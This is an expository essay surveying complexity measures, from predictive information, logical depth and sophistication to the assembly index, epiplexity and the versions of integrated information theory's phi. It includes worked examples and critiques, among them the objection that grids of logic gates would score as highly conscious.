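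On this account, several of the older measures are sound but have misleading names. Wiesner and Ladyman classify thermodynamic depth as a measure of disorder, effective complexity as a measure of order, statistical complexity as a measure of order and memory, and logical depth as a measure of order and history. If so, most of the disagreement in the table is unsurprising, because the measures rank systems by different properties, much as height and weight rank people differently.

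Some of their classifications are too neat. They argue that statistical complexity rises steadily with order, because for a fixed number of causal states it is highest when a sequence is perfectly periodic. But the sticky sequence has the same number of causal states (two) and the same C_mu (1 bit) as the period-two sequence, although it is much less predictable.

Wiesner and Ladyman also take a side in the argument about equilibrium. Crutchfield and colleagues pointed out that a liquid crystal at equilibrium has plenty of structure, but on Wiesner and Ladyman's account it fails one of the conditions for being a complex system. They can accommodate it because they separate the order of a complex system from the order that such a system produces. For example, a honeycomb is highly ordered, but the complex system is the hive that produces it.

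Dividing complexity into features does not justify every measure. The formula h(1 − h) rises and then falls as disorder increases, so it measures neither disorder nor order, and it contains no information about memory. The account would also be too flexible if its defenders could answer each new disagreement by naming another feature. It can be tested only by checking whether two measures meant to capture the same feature agree. Wiesner and Ladyman offer both variance and entropy as measures of disorder, but the two disagree for some random variables.

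## 2001–2026: Proofs of equivalence and new measures

Showing that two measures agree on every object requires a proof, although one example is enough to show that they disagree. After 2000, researchers proved that several measures based on programs are nearly the same quantity on different scales. Measures based on probabilities remained distinct from these, although one group argued that only one probability-based measure is possible.

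### Predictive information

Bialek, Nemenman and Tishby (2001), in *Predictability, complexity and learning*, start from what they call predictive information, the mutual information between the last T symbols of a sequence and its entire future. The entropy of T symbols can be written as

H(T) = hT + S₁(T),

where h is the entropy rate and S₁ grows more slowly than T. The predictive information is S₁(T). If S₁ settles down to a constant, that constant is the excess entropy, E. Bialek and colleagues were more interested in sequences for which it never settles down.

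They simulated three chains of a billion small magnets, each pointing up or down. In the first chain, neighbouring magnets interacted with a fixed strength. In the second, the strength was reset at random every 400,000 magnets. In the third, the strengths also changed, and distant magnets interacted too. In all three chains, the entropy of a block of magnets soon grew linearly with the block's length. The remainder after subtracting this linear part was constant for the first chain, grew logarithmically with block length for the second, and grew as a power of block length for the third.

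The difference reflects how much there is to learn. In the first chain, only the last magnet helps to predict the next one. In the second, a longer block gives a better estimate of the current strength. In the third, longer blocks reveal more and more strengths. For a source with K unknown parameters, the predictive information after N observations is about (K/2) log₂ N bits. A coin with an unknown bias has one parameter, so its predictive information rises by one bit each time the number of tosses quadruples.

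The argument for uniqueness has four conditions:

1. The measure is an average over everything a source might emit, and not a property of one sequence.
2. It obeys the rules from which Shannon derived entropy. It rises with the number of equally likely signals, adds up over independent parts, and is a weighted sum when a signal results from a series of choices. Only entropy satisfies these rules.
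3. It does not depend on the units in which an observer records a continuous signal. Halving the unit of length adds one bit to the entropy of every reading, so the term hT has to go.
4. It does not change when someone transforms the sequence by mixing symbols within a short window of time. This removes any constant part of S₁.

Only the part of S₁ that grows without limit is left. Bialek and colleagues regard this as "a conclusive answer" to how to measure the complexity of a process that generates a time series.

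The fourth condition is the easiest to reject. A golden mean sequence, in which no two 0s are adjacent, becomes the even process if each symbol is replaced by 0 when it and the symbol before it are both 1, and by 1 otherwise. Each new symbol depends on only two neighbouring symbols, yet the transformation raises E from 0.252 bits to 0.918. A measure that satisfies the fourth condition must therefore treat the two processes as equally complex. It in fact gives zero to both, as well as to the sticky sequence and every periodic sequence, because S₁ settles to a constant for all of them. The argument therefore ends the dispute between E and statistical complexity over these processes without addressing what was in dispute.

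Bialek and colleagues defend the condition with the example of two readers who expect different numbers of spelling mistakes in a text. Since the neighbouring letters show how to correct a mistake, the readers should still agree on how complex the text is. This is reasonable for someone interested in the subject of a long article, but less so for someone building a forecasting device, who has to provide every bit of memory it uses.

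The result also describes how predictive information grows with the number of observations, rather than giving a single value. Suppose one source has √N bits of predictive information after N observations, and another has 1,000 unknown parameters and therefore about 500 log₂ N bits. After 100 million observations, the first has 10,000 bits and the second about 13,300. After a billion, the first has about 31,600 and the second about 14,900. The first source is more complex in the long run, but an observer may never collect enough data for this to matter. Bialek and colleagues make the same point about learning in animals. They also cite a reanalysis of Shannon's experiments, in which readers guessed the next letter of an English text. The reanalysis suggests that the predictive information of English grows roughly as the square root of the text's length.

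### A threshold for extreme depth

Logical depth is the running time of a near-shortest program for a string, and effective complexity is the length of the simplest good model of it. Ay and colleagues proved that a string with more than a little effective complexity must be extremely deep, even though the two definitions have no obvious connection.

Let C(x) be the length of the shortest program for x when programs do not have to mark their own end. The threshold is K(C(x)), the number of bits needed to specify that length, plus some constants. For a string of a million bits, K(C(x)) is roughly 20 bits. Let f be any increasing function that a short program can calculate, such as f(n) = 2^(2ⁿ). If the effective complexity of x exceeds the threshold by slightly more than the length of the program for f, the depth of x exceeds f(C(x)). With this example of f, if the shortest program for x has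 1,000 bits, the depth is more than 2^(2^1000) steps.

The proof is by contrapositive. Suppose that some near-shortest program prints x within f(C(x)) steps. Then x belongs to the set of all strings that programs of about that length print within the time limit. This set counts as a good model, like the similar set that fits novels and genomes equally well. Specifying it takes little more than C(x) and f, so the effective complexity of x is below the threshold.

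The theorem requires that the tolerance in the definition of effective complexity be large enough to admit this model, and that K(x) exceed C(x) by about the usual amount, which it does for most strings.

Ay and colleagues compare the threshold to a phase transition, such as freezing. Depth is always enormous above the threshold but can take any value below it. Random strings fall just short of the threshold, and most of them are as shallow as a string can be.

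### The Busy Beaver scale

Antunes and colleagues proved a closer relationship by converting running times into program lengths. They used the Busy Beaver function, B(n), which is the longest running time among programs of at most n bits that eventually stop. B grows faster than any function that a program can calculate, so it is uncomputable.

The inverse function, bb(t), is the length of the shortest program that runs for at least t steps and then stops. Rescaled logical depth is bb applied to logical depth. It is measured in bits, as is sophistication, the length of the program that encodes a string's regularities. Rescaling never reverses the order of two strings, but it can give the same value to strings with different logical depths.

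Both quantities depend on a tolerance, c, the number of bits by which a description may exceed the shortest one. Write depth_c(x) for the rescaled depth and soph_c(x) for the sophistication. The theorem is that for some constant e and all sufficiently long strings x, whatever the value of c,

depth_{c + e log|x|}(x) ≤ soph_c(x) + e log|x|,

soph_{c + e log|x|}(x) ≤ depth_c(x) + e log|x|.

Here |x| is the length of x. The measures' values therefore agree up to a logarithmic term, provided the tolerance can also change by a logarithmic term.

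To prove the first inequality, suppose that a program p and an input d form a two-part description of x. The definition of sophistication requires p to stop on every input, so p has a longest running time over all inputs of the same length as d. A program that contains p and the length of d can compute this time and then run for at least as long. This program is only slightly longer than p, so the rescaled depth of x is at most the length of p plus a logarithmic term.

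For the second inequality, suppose that a near-shortest program for x has k bits and stops no later than some program of l bits.

1. Run all programs of k bits and all programs of l bits in parallel. List the outputs of the k-bit programs as they appear, and add a marker to the list whenever an l-bit program stops.
2. The list has at most 2ˡ markers, and x appears before the last one.
3. The markers cut the list into segments. The segment that contains x serves as its model. Specifying it takes about l bits, because one only has to say how many markers come before it.
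4. If the segment contains 2ᵐ strings, the position of x within it takes m bits. The whole list has at most 2ᵏ strings, so it has room for at most 2^(k−m) segments of this size, and k − m bits are enough to pick one out.
5. The two parts add up to about k bits, so the description is nearly as short as possible.

The theorem also covers effective complexity. Ay and colleagues' proof had already implied that effective complexity cannot be much larger than rescaled depth, and Antunes and colleagues proved that it cannot be much smaller either. According to their survey of earlier results, it makes little difference whether the models are sets, probability distributions or programs that always stop.

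The logarithmic terms cannot be replaced by constants. For any large fixed tolerance, Antunes and colleagues constructed strings whose rescaled depth is close to their full length, while their sophistication stays below a limit that does not depend on length. This is partly because the point where a two-part description is divided carries information that its length does not count. A 1,000-bit description can be divided in 1,001 places, so the choice of place carries about 10 extra bits. But a related result by Bauwens, a coauthor, shows that constants are not enough even when programs have to mark their own end.

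### Instability

Antunes and colleagues also proved that a small change in tolerance can make most of a string's sophistication disappear. For some constant e and any sufficiently large c, there are infinitely many strings x for which

soph_c(x) − soph_{c + e log c}(x) ≥ ¾|x|.

If such a string has a million bits, its sophistication falls by at least 750,000 bits. The increase in tolerance that causes this drop depends only on c, so it is the same for a string of a billion bits. With a slightly larger increase, the drop can be as close to the string's full length as one likes.

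Sophistication is therefore a curve rather than a single number, and the equivalence theorem compares two curves. If both curves drop sharply, they may do so at slightly different tolerances. At a tolerance between the two drops, one measure may be near its maximum while the other is near zero.

Luís Antunes and Lance Fortnow had tried to avoid this problem with "coarse sophistication", the lowest value of soph_c(x) + c over all tolerances c. This gives a single number, but Bédard objects in *Relativity of Depth and Sophistication* (2020) that it undervalues the most sophisticated strings. Consider a million-bit string whose shortest program has 900,000 bits and which has no useful model between "any string of a million bits" and the string itself. Ignoring logarithmic terms, its sophistication is 900,000 for any tolerance below 100,000 and zero above that, so its coarse sophistication is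 only 100,000. A similar string with a shortest program of 600,000 bits has a lower sophistication at low tolerances (600,000) but a higher coarse sophistication (400,000).

### Depth and sophistication with outside information

Strings like these are called antistochastic. Bédard used them to show that depth and sophistication can differ again when a program has access to outside information.

Alexey Milovanov proved that antistochastic strings have a hologram-like property. If the shortest program for such a string has k bits, then any k bits of the string, with a little extra advice, are enough to recover the rest. Suppose an antistochastic string of a million bits has a shortest program of 700,000 bits and is split into two halves, x and y. The table leaves out logarithmic terms.

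| | Sophistication | Rescaled depth |
|---|---|---|
| x alone | 0 | 0 |
| x and y together | 700,000 | 700,000 |
| y for a program that has x | 200,000 | 700,000 |

On its own, x is as incompressible as coin tosses, so both measures are zero for it. Anyone who has x needs only another 200,000 bits to recover y, so the sophistication of y given x is 200,000. But the recovery takes about as long as the slowest program of 700,000 bits.

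A program of 200,000 bits could not run for that long without x. Bédard traces the difference to information in x about which programs eventually stop. This information is useless until a program supplies enough of the missing bits, and then all 500,000 bits of x become useful at once.

The result depends on the scale used for time. The table uses a Busy Beaver scale based on programs that have no outside information. Bédard also constructed a scale from programs that are given x, which makes depth equivalent to sophistication again. However, only the original scale has a simple rule for pairs. Under a technical condition, the depth of a pair on that scale is the larger of the depth of x and the depth of y given x, which is 700,000 in the example. The same rule for sophistication would give 200,000, so it needs a correction of 500,000 bits.

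### How much the agreement counts

This convergence is better evidence than agreement between measures designed to be low for crystals and coin tosses. Bennett started from the time it takes to produce an object, and Kolmogorov and Koppel from the size of a model. Their definitions did not make it obvious that the two approaches would match. The rescaling also preserves order, so it does not hide reversed rankings.

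But the Busy Beaver scale hides almost every observable difference. A program that counts to 10^100 needs only a short loop and a few bits to specify the limit, yet it would run for longer than any real computer could. Every feasible running time therefore has a rescaled value no greater than the length of this program. Bennett's original measure distinguishes a string that takes a billion steps from one that takes a trillion, but on the Busy Beaver scale this difference falls within the logarithmic terms. For any string that a feasible computation produces from a near-shortest program, the theorem shows only that all three measures are close to zero.

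The agreement is nontrivial for strings that encode a lot of information about which programs stop. If Levin's Independence Postulate is true, no such string occurs in nature. Bédard speculates instead that some of what looks like noise in the universe may be pieces of antistochastic strings. He offers no evidence, and it would be hard to find any, because such a piece looks exactly like a series of coin tosses.

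The measures also share the assumption that the right description of an object is close to the shortest one, so they may have converged on a concept other than organization. Antunes and colleagues report that the first digits of the number of programs that stop are enough to compute a near-minimal model of x, so the model contains mostly information about stopping. Nikolay Vereshchagin argued that such a model is sometimes hardly a version of x with the noise removed. He proposed accepting only models that can be computed from x by a short program that stops on every input. This requirement makes the models more meaningful, but the resulting version of sophistication is no longer equivalent to the other measures. It can be much larger than the usual version, and strings with a high value can appear in some experiments with non-negligible probability.

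I would call this a genuine convergence between formal definitions, and weak evidence that they capture what people mean by "complex".

### The digits of pi

No similar theorem connects statistical complexity, the memory needed for the best possible forecast, with Kolmogorov complexity, as the binary digits of π illustrate. Nobody has proved that every block of these digits is as frequent as it would be among coin tosses. If it is, earlier digits do not change the observed frequencies of the next one, so there is only one causal state and the statistical complexity is zero, as it is for coin tosses. But a short program can print the digits of π, so their Kolmogorov complexity is tiny, while that of a long series of coin tosses is almost always high.

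| Sequence | K of the first n symbols | Statistical complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | log₂ n | 0 |
| Digits of π | log₂ n | 0 |
| Sticky, 0.9 | 0.47n | 1 |
| Fair coin | n | 0 |

π ranks level with the coin and below the sticky sequence in statistical complexity, but it ranks lowest in Kolmogorov complexity, where the coin ranks highest. Rescaling one column cannot produce the other, even with a Busy Beaver function, because the two measures apply to different objects. Kolmogorov complexity is a property of one string, while statistical complexity is a property of a source and depends only on its probabilities. Someone who recognized the digits of π could predict every one, but would need more and more memory to keep track of the position.

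Okamoto (2019), in *A Unified Paradigm of Organized Complexity and Semantic Information Theory*, sorts existing measures by this distinction and argues that a good measure should handle both kinds of object. Okamoto also objects that statistical complexity measures how a machine's time is spread over its states but ignores how complicated its outputs are. For example, a block of 999,999 zeros and a single 1, repeated forever, has a statistical complexity of 19.9 bits. A repeated block of a million coin tosses has the same statistical complexity, although its shortest description is about a million bits long.

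Okamoto instead measures a source's complexity by the size of the smallest logic circuit that reproduces it to within a chosen error. The circuit may use random bits, which do not count towards its size. A chimpanzee hitting keys at random has low complexity, because a small circuit can pass random bits straight to the output. The source of a passage by Shakespeare should need a large circuit, whether he chose among hundreds of phrasings or had only one in mind.

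Unlike Kolmogorov complexity, this measure is computable, since one can check every circuit smaller than one known to work. But there are about 2^1000 candidates with descriptions of up to 1,000 bits, so the method is practical only for tiny circuits. Okamoto shows that the measure meets five criteria, including low values for both regular and random objects. As with the one-hump criterion, this is weak evidence for the measure, because the criteria guided its design.

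### The assembly index

The assembly index counts the fewest joins needed to build an object from basic parts, when anything already built can be reused. BANANA takes four joins: N and A make NA, two NAs make NANA, B and A make BA, and BA and NANA make BANANA. Adding one letter at a time would take five. The chemist Lee Cronin, the physicist Sara Walker and their colleagues apply the index to molecules, as a possible sign of life or selection.

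For strings, the index rises with randomness. A million zeros take at most 25 joins, because each join can double the length. Nearly every series of a million coin tosses takes more than 30,000, because 30,000 joins can be made in too few ways to produce more than a tiny fraction of all million-bit strings. Proponents of the index therefore also consider how many identical copies of an object exist, since a long random object is unlikely to occur twice.

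Hector Zenil's research group argues that the assembly index reduces to compression, and its proponents disagree. For strings, the answer depends largely on what "reduces" means. A list of the joins that build a string is a compressed description of it. Each join names two objects that already exist, so listing *a* joins takes about 2*a* log₂ *a* bits, and a string with a low index must have a low Kolmogorov complexity. But a string with a low Kolmogorov complexity can have a high index. If the first million binary digits of π contain no more repetition than coin tosses do, their index is above 30,000, although a short program prints them.

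The assembly index also differs from Lempel–Ziv compression, a common method that replaces repeated stretches with instructions to copy earlier ones. In a version that lets a copy overlap its source, 1,024 zeros take two instructions, one to write a 0 and one to keep copying the previous symbol. The string 0110 takes four. The strings' assembly indices are 10 and 3, so the two measures rank them in opposite orders. The index measures compression by reuse, but it is not equivalent to Kolmogorov complexity or to every practical compressor. This does not settle whether the index is useful in chemistry, which depends on whether high-index molecules found in many copies reliably indicate selection.

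### Epiplexity

In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi and colleagues return to two-part descriptions but limit the model's running time. Among the probabilistic models that run within the limit, they choose the one that minimizes its length plus the average number of bits needed to encode the data with it. The length of the chosen model is the epiplexity, and the remaining bits are the time-bounded entropy.

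The time limit changes what counts as noise. Suppose a secure pseudorandom generator turns a random 100-bit key into a million bits. An observer with unlimited time could try all 2^100 keys and find a short model and 100 bits of noise. An observer with a realistic time limit could not tell the output from coin tosses, so they would find an even simpler model and a million bits of noise.

The time limit also rules out the uninformative model that made effective complexity nearly zero for novels and genomes. The observer has to describe regularities of language and plot instead, so novels can have high epiplexity.

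The drawback of epiplexity is that its rankings depend on the observer. A library of encrypted novels has almost no epiplexity for someone who cannot break the cipher, less than a book of nursery rhymes, but it has more than the book for someone with enough time to break it.

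## 1994–2014: Integrated information from its origin to version 3.0

Epiplexity can depend on the observer because it measures what an observer can learn. According to integrated information theory, however, phi is the amount of consciousness in a system, and whether a patient is conscious does not depend on who measures it. Each system should therefore have one correct value of phi, but Griffith (2014), in *A Principled Infotheoretic φ-like Measure*, counts at least three different measures that have been called phi.

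### Neural complexity

In 1994, before founding the theory, the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed a related measure, neural complexity, with Olaf Sporns and Gerald Edelman. It is meant to be high when a system's parts do different things (differentiation) but still influence one another (integration). *Measuring the Complexity of Consciousness* traces this pairing to the psychologist William James, who thought of conscious states as integrated yet diverse.

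In its usual form, neural complexity takes a group of k elements and calculates the mutual information between that group and the rest of the system. It averages this over all groups of the same size and adds up the averages:

C_N = Σ ⟨I(group of k; the rest)⟩, for k = 1, 2, …, n/2.

Four independent coin tosses have a neural complexity of zero. Four elements that always agree have 2 bits, because every group shares 1 bit with the rest, both for k = 1 and for k = 2. Two independent pairs whose partners always agree have 2.33 bits. For k = 1, each element still shares 1 bit with the other three. For k = 2, the four elements can be split two against two in three ways. Two of these splits separate both sets of partners and give 2 bits each, while the third keeps partners together and gives zero, so the average is 1.33 bits.

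Averaging over divisions gives two unconnected pairs a higher score than four elements that always agree, even though separating the two pairs loses no information. Phi uses only the weakest division, which here is the one between the pairs, so it is zero.

### Why phi needs a single formula

In *An information integration theory of consciousness*, Tononi (2004) argued from two thought experiments. The first compares a person with a photodiode that beeps when a screen lights up. Both can tell light from dark, but the photodiode has only two states, so its response carries 1 bit of information, while a person who sees a blank screen rules out every frame of every film that anyone could make. Consciousness therefore seems to require a lot of information.

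The second thought experiment is about a camera chip with a million photodiodes. The chip has 2^1,000,000 possible states, but Tononi assumed that nobody would believe the camera is conscious. The chip could be cut into separate photodiodes without changing how the camera works, whereas disconnecting the parts of a brain that support consciousness is disastrous. He concluded that the quantity of consciousness is a system's capacity to integrate information, and he used phi to measure it.

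This is a claim of identity, which is much stronger than saying that phi rises and falls with consciousness. Doctors can use several imperfect tests for one disease, but two different formulas can't both *be* the amount of consciousness. Barrett and Mediano (2019), in *The Φ measure of integrated information is not well-defined*, point out that the theory treats consciousness as a fundamental property, like mass or charge. They argue that this is plausible only if no other formula for phi is consistent with the theory's axioms. Forecasters can keep both excess entropy and statistical complexity, even though the two measures disagree, because each is useful to them. Usefulness can't justify keeping rival versions of phi if phi is supposed to be the amount of consciousness.

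### The 2004 version: noise across a cut

Tononi's 2004 calculation measures how strongly two parts of a system can affect each other.

1. Divide the system into two parts, A and B.
2. Replace the outputs of A with random noise, so that every pattern is equally likely, and calculate the mutual information between the noise and B's response. This is the effective information from A to B, EI(A→B).
3. Do the same from B to A, and add the two results.
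4. Repeat this for every division in two, and find the division with the smallest total relative to the capacity of its smaller part. Tononi called this the minimum information bipartition. Phi is the total for that division, before dividing by capacity.

The noise tests every effect that A could have on B, including effects that rarely occur when the system is left alone. It also ensures that any shared information comes from A's influence on B, because B has no influence on the noise.

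Two nodes that copy each other at every step can be divided in only one way. Noise in the first node fully determines the next state of the second, so EI is 1 bit in that direction. It is also 1 bit in the other direction, and phi is 2 bits.

Step 4 compares the information lost in each division relative to capacity, because cutting off a single element usually loses little information, even in a well-connected system. In a ring of four nodes, each copying the one before it, cutting off one node loses 2 bits, and so does cutting the ring into two neighbouring pairs. The smaller part has a capacity of 1 bit in the first case and 2 bits in the second, so the division into pairs loses less relative to capacity and is the weakest.

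Tononi applied the calculation to every subset of a system. A subset with positive phi is a complex, unless it lies inside a larger subset with higher phi. In his theory, complexes are the subjects of experience.

Tononi used small simulated networks to explain facts about the brain. A network he optimized for phi reached 74 bits. Its elements had different patterns of connections, but each could be reached from all the others. Making the connections uniform or splitting the network into modules lowered phi considerably. A network of three modules, each with eight strongly connected elements, broke up into three complexes of 20 bits each. Tononi suggested that the cerebellum contributes little to consciousness because it breaks up in the same way. It has more neurons than the cerebral cortex, but distant patches of it barely interact.

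Phi did not require feedback in this version. Tononi calculated a phi of 10 bits both for a chain of four elements, each connected only to the next, and for a network in which one element sends connections to the other three.

### The 2008 version: what the present says about the past

The 2004 version describes what a system is capable of, whatever state it is in. In *Integrated Information in Discrete Dynamical Systems*, Balduzzi and Tononi (2008) saw the earlier work's neglect of time and changing dynamics as a drawback. They replaced the 2004 version with a measure that gives a value for each state.

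Their calculation starts by treating all the system's previous states as equally likely. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each previous state, given the present one. For example, suppose each of three nodes turns on if and only if both of the others were on. If only the third node is now on, the previous state must have had only the first two on. This narrows eight possible states to one, which is 3 bits of information. If all three nodes are now off, four previous states remain possible, and the information is only 1 bit.

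The next step is to see how much of this the parts could reveal on their own. Each part has its own probabilities for its past, calculated by treating everything outside it as noise. Phi is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the whole's probabilities from the product of the parts' probabilities:

φ(x) = D( p(past | x) ‖ Π p(past of part k | its present state) ).

The parts are those of the minimum information partition. As in 2004, this is the weakest division after an adjustment for capacity, but it can now have more than two parts. For m parts, the adjustment divides by (m − 1) times the capacity of the smallest part.

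In the copying pair, the present state of both nodes together determines their previous state exactly. The present state of a single node carries no information about its own past, because the node only copied the other one. The true past therefore has a probability of 1 given the whole, but 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 given the parts separately, so phi is log₂ 4 = 2 bits, the same as the 2004 value. If only one node in a pair copies the other, phi is 1 bit under both versions.

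Technical choices in the 2008 method can change phi substantially. Balduzzi and Tononi counted leaving the system whole as one of the possible divisions and assigned it a value equal to all the information the system generates. They considered a unit that turns on only if eight other units were all on. Using this option, they calculated a phi of 8 bits when the unit is on. Griffith notes that later work dropped the option. Without it, the weakest division cuts off a single input, and phi is 1 bit.

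Balduzzi and Tononi themselves doubted that the 8 bits were real, because no physical component can process many inputs at a single point and instant. When they built the unit from two-input AND gates, phi fell to 1 bit. They concluded that one must analyse a system at the level of its elementary components.

Griffith found a stranger problem in a system of two nodes. At each step, the first turns on if either node was on, and the second copies the first's previous state. Suppose the first is now on and the second is off. The first must have been off, because the second copied it, so the second must have been on. Taken alone, the first node's current state gives only a 1/3 probability that it was off, and the second's gives a 1/2 probability that it was on. Together the parts give the true past a probability of 1/6, so phi is log₂ 6, or 2.58 bits, although the whole system can hold only 2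 bits. Phi is supposed to be the part of a system's information that is irreducible to its parts, but here it is larger than the total because the divergence also counts the first node's misleading evidence about its own past.

### Version 3.0: causes, effects and concepts

Oizumi, Albantakis and Tononi (2014), in *From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness*, rebuilt the theory on five axioms: experience exists, has structure, is specific, is unified, and has definite borders. For each axiom they stated a matching postulate about physical systems. This version, 3.0, has two kinds of phi.

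Small phi, φ, belongs to a mechanism, which can be a single element or a group. The present state of a mechanism makes some past states of the system more likely than others, and some future states too. Krohn and Ostwald (2016), in *Computing Integrated Information*, write its integrated information as

φ = min(φ_cause, φ_effect).

Each term is the distance between the probabilities with the mechanism whole and the probabilities with it cut in the way that changes them least. The cause term measures this distance for past states, and the effect term measures it for future states. A mechanism may constrain many groups of elements, so Oizumi and colleagues keep only the past group and the future group with the greatest distances. If φ is positive for these groups, the mechanism and the probabilities it specifies for them form a "concept".

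Large Phi, Φ, belongs to a whole system and is calculated from all its concepts.

1. List the system's concepts and the φ of each.
2. Choose one part of the system and replace its connections to the rest with noise, leaving the connections in the other direction intact.
3. Measure how much this changes the concepts.
4. Find the cut that changes them least. The size of that change is Φ.
5. Repeat the calculation for all overlapping sets of elements. Only the set with the highest Φ is a complex.

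Oizumi and colleagues illustrate the procedure with a connected OR gate, AND gate and XOR gate. The three gates can form seven mechanisms, six of which have concepts in the state the researchers chose. The least damaging cut removes the connections from the OR and AND gates to the XOR gate and destroys four of the six concepts.

Taking the minimum of cause and effect excludes anything that is connected in only one direction. Oizumi and colleagues compare this to a company board. An employee who types up recordings of the board's meetings is affected by the board, but he is not an integral part of it if he can't give feedback. Similarly, a purely feed-forward network, in which signals never return to an earlier layer, has a Φ of zero. They describe a feedback network with 17 concepts and a Φ of 0.76, and a larger feed-forward network that gives the same outputs for at least four time steps.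 According to their theory, only the feedback network is conscious.

### The earth mover's distance

Version 3.0 also measures the distance between probability distributions differently, using the earth mover's distance. This measure treats each distribution as piles of earth and calculates the least work needed to turn one into the other, where work is the amount of probability moved times the distance it moves. For binary elements, the distance between two states is the number of elements that differ.

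Suppose a mechanism shows that two nodes were certainly both off (00). One cut would leave 00 and 01 equally likely, and another would do the same for 00 and 11. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is 1 bit in both cases. The earth mover's distance is 0.5 for the first cut and 1 for the second, because half of the probability has to move one step in the first case and two in the second.

Oizumi and colleagues wanted this difference because, from a system's own perspective, it should matter whether one element or two have changed. Moon and Pae (2018), in *Making Sense of Consciousness as Integrated Information*, add that the Kullback–Leibler divergence has no upper limit, besides being asymmetric. However, Griffith points out that measures in information theory normally stay the same when someone relabels the states, whereas the earth mover's distance does not. If 01 and 11 swapped labels in the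 example, the two cuts would swap distances. The results are also no longer in bits.

### The copying pair under version 3.0

In the copying pair, each node's state reveals the other's previous state and determines its next one. Cutting the connection makes the other node equally likely to have been on or off, so half of the probability moves one step and φ_cause is 0.5. φ_effect is also 0.5, so φ is 0.5 for each node. The two nodes together add no third concept, because they already specify separately everything they specify jointly.

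Replacing the connection from the first node to the second with noise removes the first node's only effect and the second node's only cause, so both concepts disappear. Each had a φ of 0.5 and was at a distance of 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 from a concept that specifies nothing. The total change is 2 × 0.5 × 1, so Φ = 1.

Oizumi and colleagues published this value for a photodiode they call "minimally conscious". It has a detector and a second element that stores whether the detector was on. When one of its two external light inputs is on, the elements copy each other.

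The table gives the values for five small systems, with the first two columns in bits. In the unreliable pair, each node copies the other correctly 80 percent of the time.

| System | 2004 | 2008 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two nodes that copy each other | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Unreliable pair | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.36 |
| One node copies the other | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Two separate copying pairs | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ring of four copying nodes | 2 | 2 | 1 |

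The 2004 and 2008 versions agree on all five systems, but only because these systems are unusually simple. Every state of a copying system is equally informative, so it makes no difference that the 2008 version is calculated for one state at a time. The state matters a great deal in the system of three nodes that each need both of the others. The versions are also not independent attempts at a definition, since Tononi was an author of every one.

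The one-way pair scores higher than the unreliable pair in the 2004 and 2008 versions but lower in version 3.0, so no rescaling that preserves order can turn the old values into the new ones. The chain of four elements that Tononi gave 10 bits in 2004 also falls to zero in version 3.0, because it is feed-forward. Under the theory, a system has some consciousness only if its phi is positive, so a one-way pair is very slightly conscious according to the older versions but not conscious according to version 3.0.

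### What changed, and why

| Change | Stated reason | Can old values be converted? |
|---|---|---|
| 2008: a value for each state instead of one for the system | The earlier work ignored time and changing dynamics | No, since one old value can correspond to several new ones |
| 3.0: the smaller of cause and effect instead of causes alone | An element needs both to make a difference within the system | No, since one-way systems fall to zero and others do not |
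| 3.0: small phi for mechanisms and large Phi for systems | The theory should describe the quality of an experience as well as its quantity | No, since Φ depends on concepts that the old formula did not identify |
| 3.0: earth mover's distance | It should matter how many elements differ | No, since equal divergences can become unequal distances |
| 3.0: no overlapping complexes | An experience has definite borders | Not relevant, since this changes which systems count and not their values |

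The last change can remove a conscious subject without altering any connection. In the 2004 and 2008 versions, a small complex with high phi could be part of a larger one with lower phi, and both counted. In one version 3.0 example, a set of five elements has a positive Φ, but three of them have a higher Φ on their own. Those three form the main complex, the other two form a minor complex, and the set of five does not count.

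The rule for choosing a scale also changed. In 2004 Tononi looked for the scale of space and time at which phi is highest. He expected that in the brain this might be small columns of neurons, instead of single neurons, over tens to hundreds of milliseconds. The 2008 paper required elementary components. Oizumi and colleagues returned to the scale with the highest phi and made this rule part of a postulate, but in their examples they assumed that the chosen elements and time steps were the right ones.

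None of the stated reasons is an experimental result. Oizumi and colleagues do cite experiments that combined magnetic stimulation of the brain with recordings of its electrical activity and found that the integration of information breaks down in deep sleep and under anaesthesia, as the theory predicts. But the 2004 version also predicts this, so the experiments cannot show which formula is correct.

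In all three versions, networks with specialized, well-connected elements also score higher than uniform or modular ones. This resembles the agreement among complexity measures about crystals and coin tosses. Tononi had been looking for a measure with this property since 1994, so the versions' agreement provides little evidence about whether any of them measures consciousness.

The axioms were supposed to give the formula a stronger justification, but Moon and Pae see a gap between the axioms and the postulates. For example, it is unclear why a mechanism must specify both causes and effects just because experience is informative. If other postulates would fit the axioms equally well, so might other formulas. The search for a formula has continued with variants for recorded brain data and with version 4.0, while *The integrated information Φ of an integrate and fire network*, published in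 2026, still uses version 3.0.

### Grids of logic gates

In 2014 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson objected that simple grids of logic gates score very high. Moon and Pae note that, under the theory, a lattice of identical gates could therefore be more conscious than a human being.

A rough calculation with the 2004 formula shows why. The example is a square sheet of XOR gates, with n gates on each side and opposite edges joined. Each gate turns on if exactly one of two neighbours was on, the one to its left or the one above it. The sheet is divided into left and right halves, and noise is put into the left half. If the right half starts in a known state, the next state of each of the n gates along its border shows which signal that gate received from the noise, so EI is n bits. EI is also n bits in the other direction, for a total of 2n. No other division has a much lower EI for its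 size, so phi is about 2n bits.

A sheet of a million gates therefore has a phi of about 2,000 bits. Tononi's optimized network had 74, although it was far smaller and used a different kind of element. Adding more gates increases the sheet's phi without limit but adds nothing that resembles perception, memory or thought.

Griffith makes a similar point with a smaller example, a ring of four copying nodes. He compares it with a network of four nodes that each respond to all four and have different thresholds. The second network has more cooperation and more variety, which are meant to raise phi. Yet under the 2008 formula its phi never exceeds 1.68 bits, while the ring's is always 2 bits. Griffith does not call the ring's score absurd, because each node does depend on another, but he sees no reason to think that this kind of integration is enough for awareness.

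Tononi accepted the result about grids. He and Balduzzi had already reported in 2008 that lattices can have high phi, although they called them inefficient. If phi is the amount of consciousness, a grid with enough phi is conscious, however implausible that seems. This is consistent with the rest of the theory, which also allows for a conscious photodiode and for unconscious machines that behave exactly like conscious ones.

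This reply is hard to reconcile with the theory's starting point. Tononi rejected plain information as a measure of consciousness because nobody would believe that a camera is conscious. Few people would believe that a grid of XOR gates is conscious either, so if intuition is good enough evidence that the camera isn't conscious, it should count as at least some evidence that the grid isn't.

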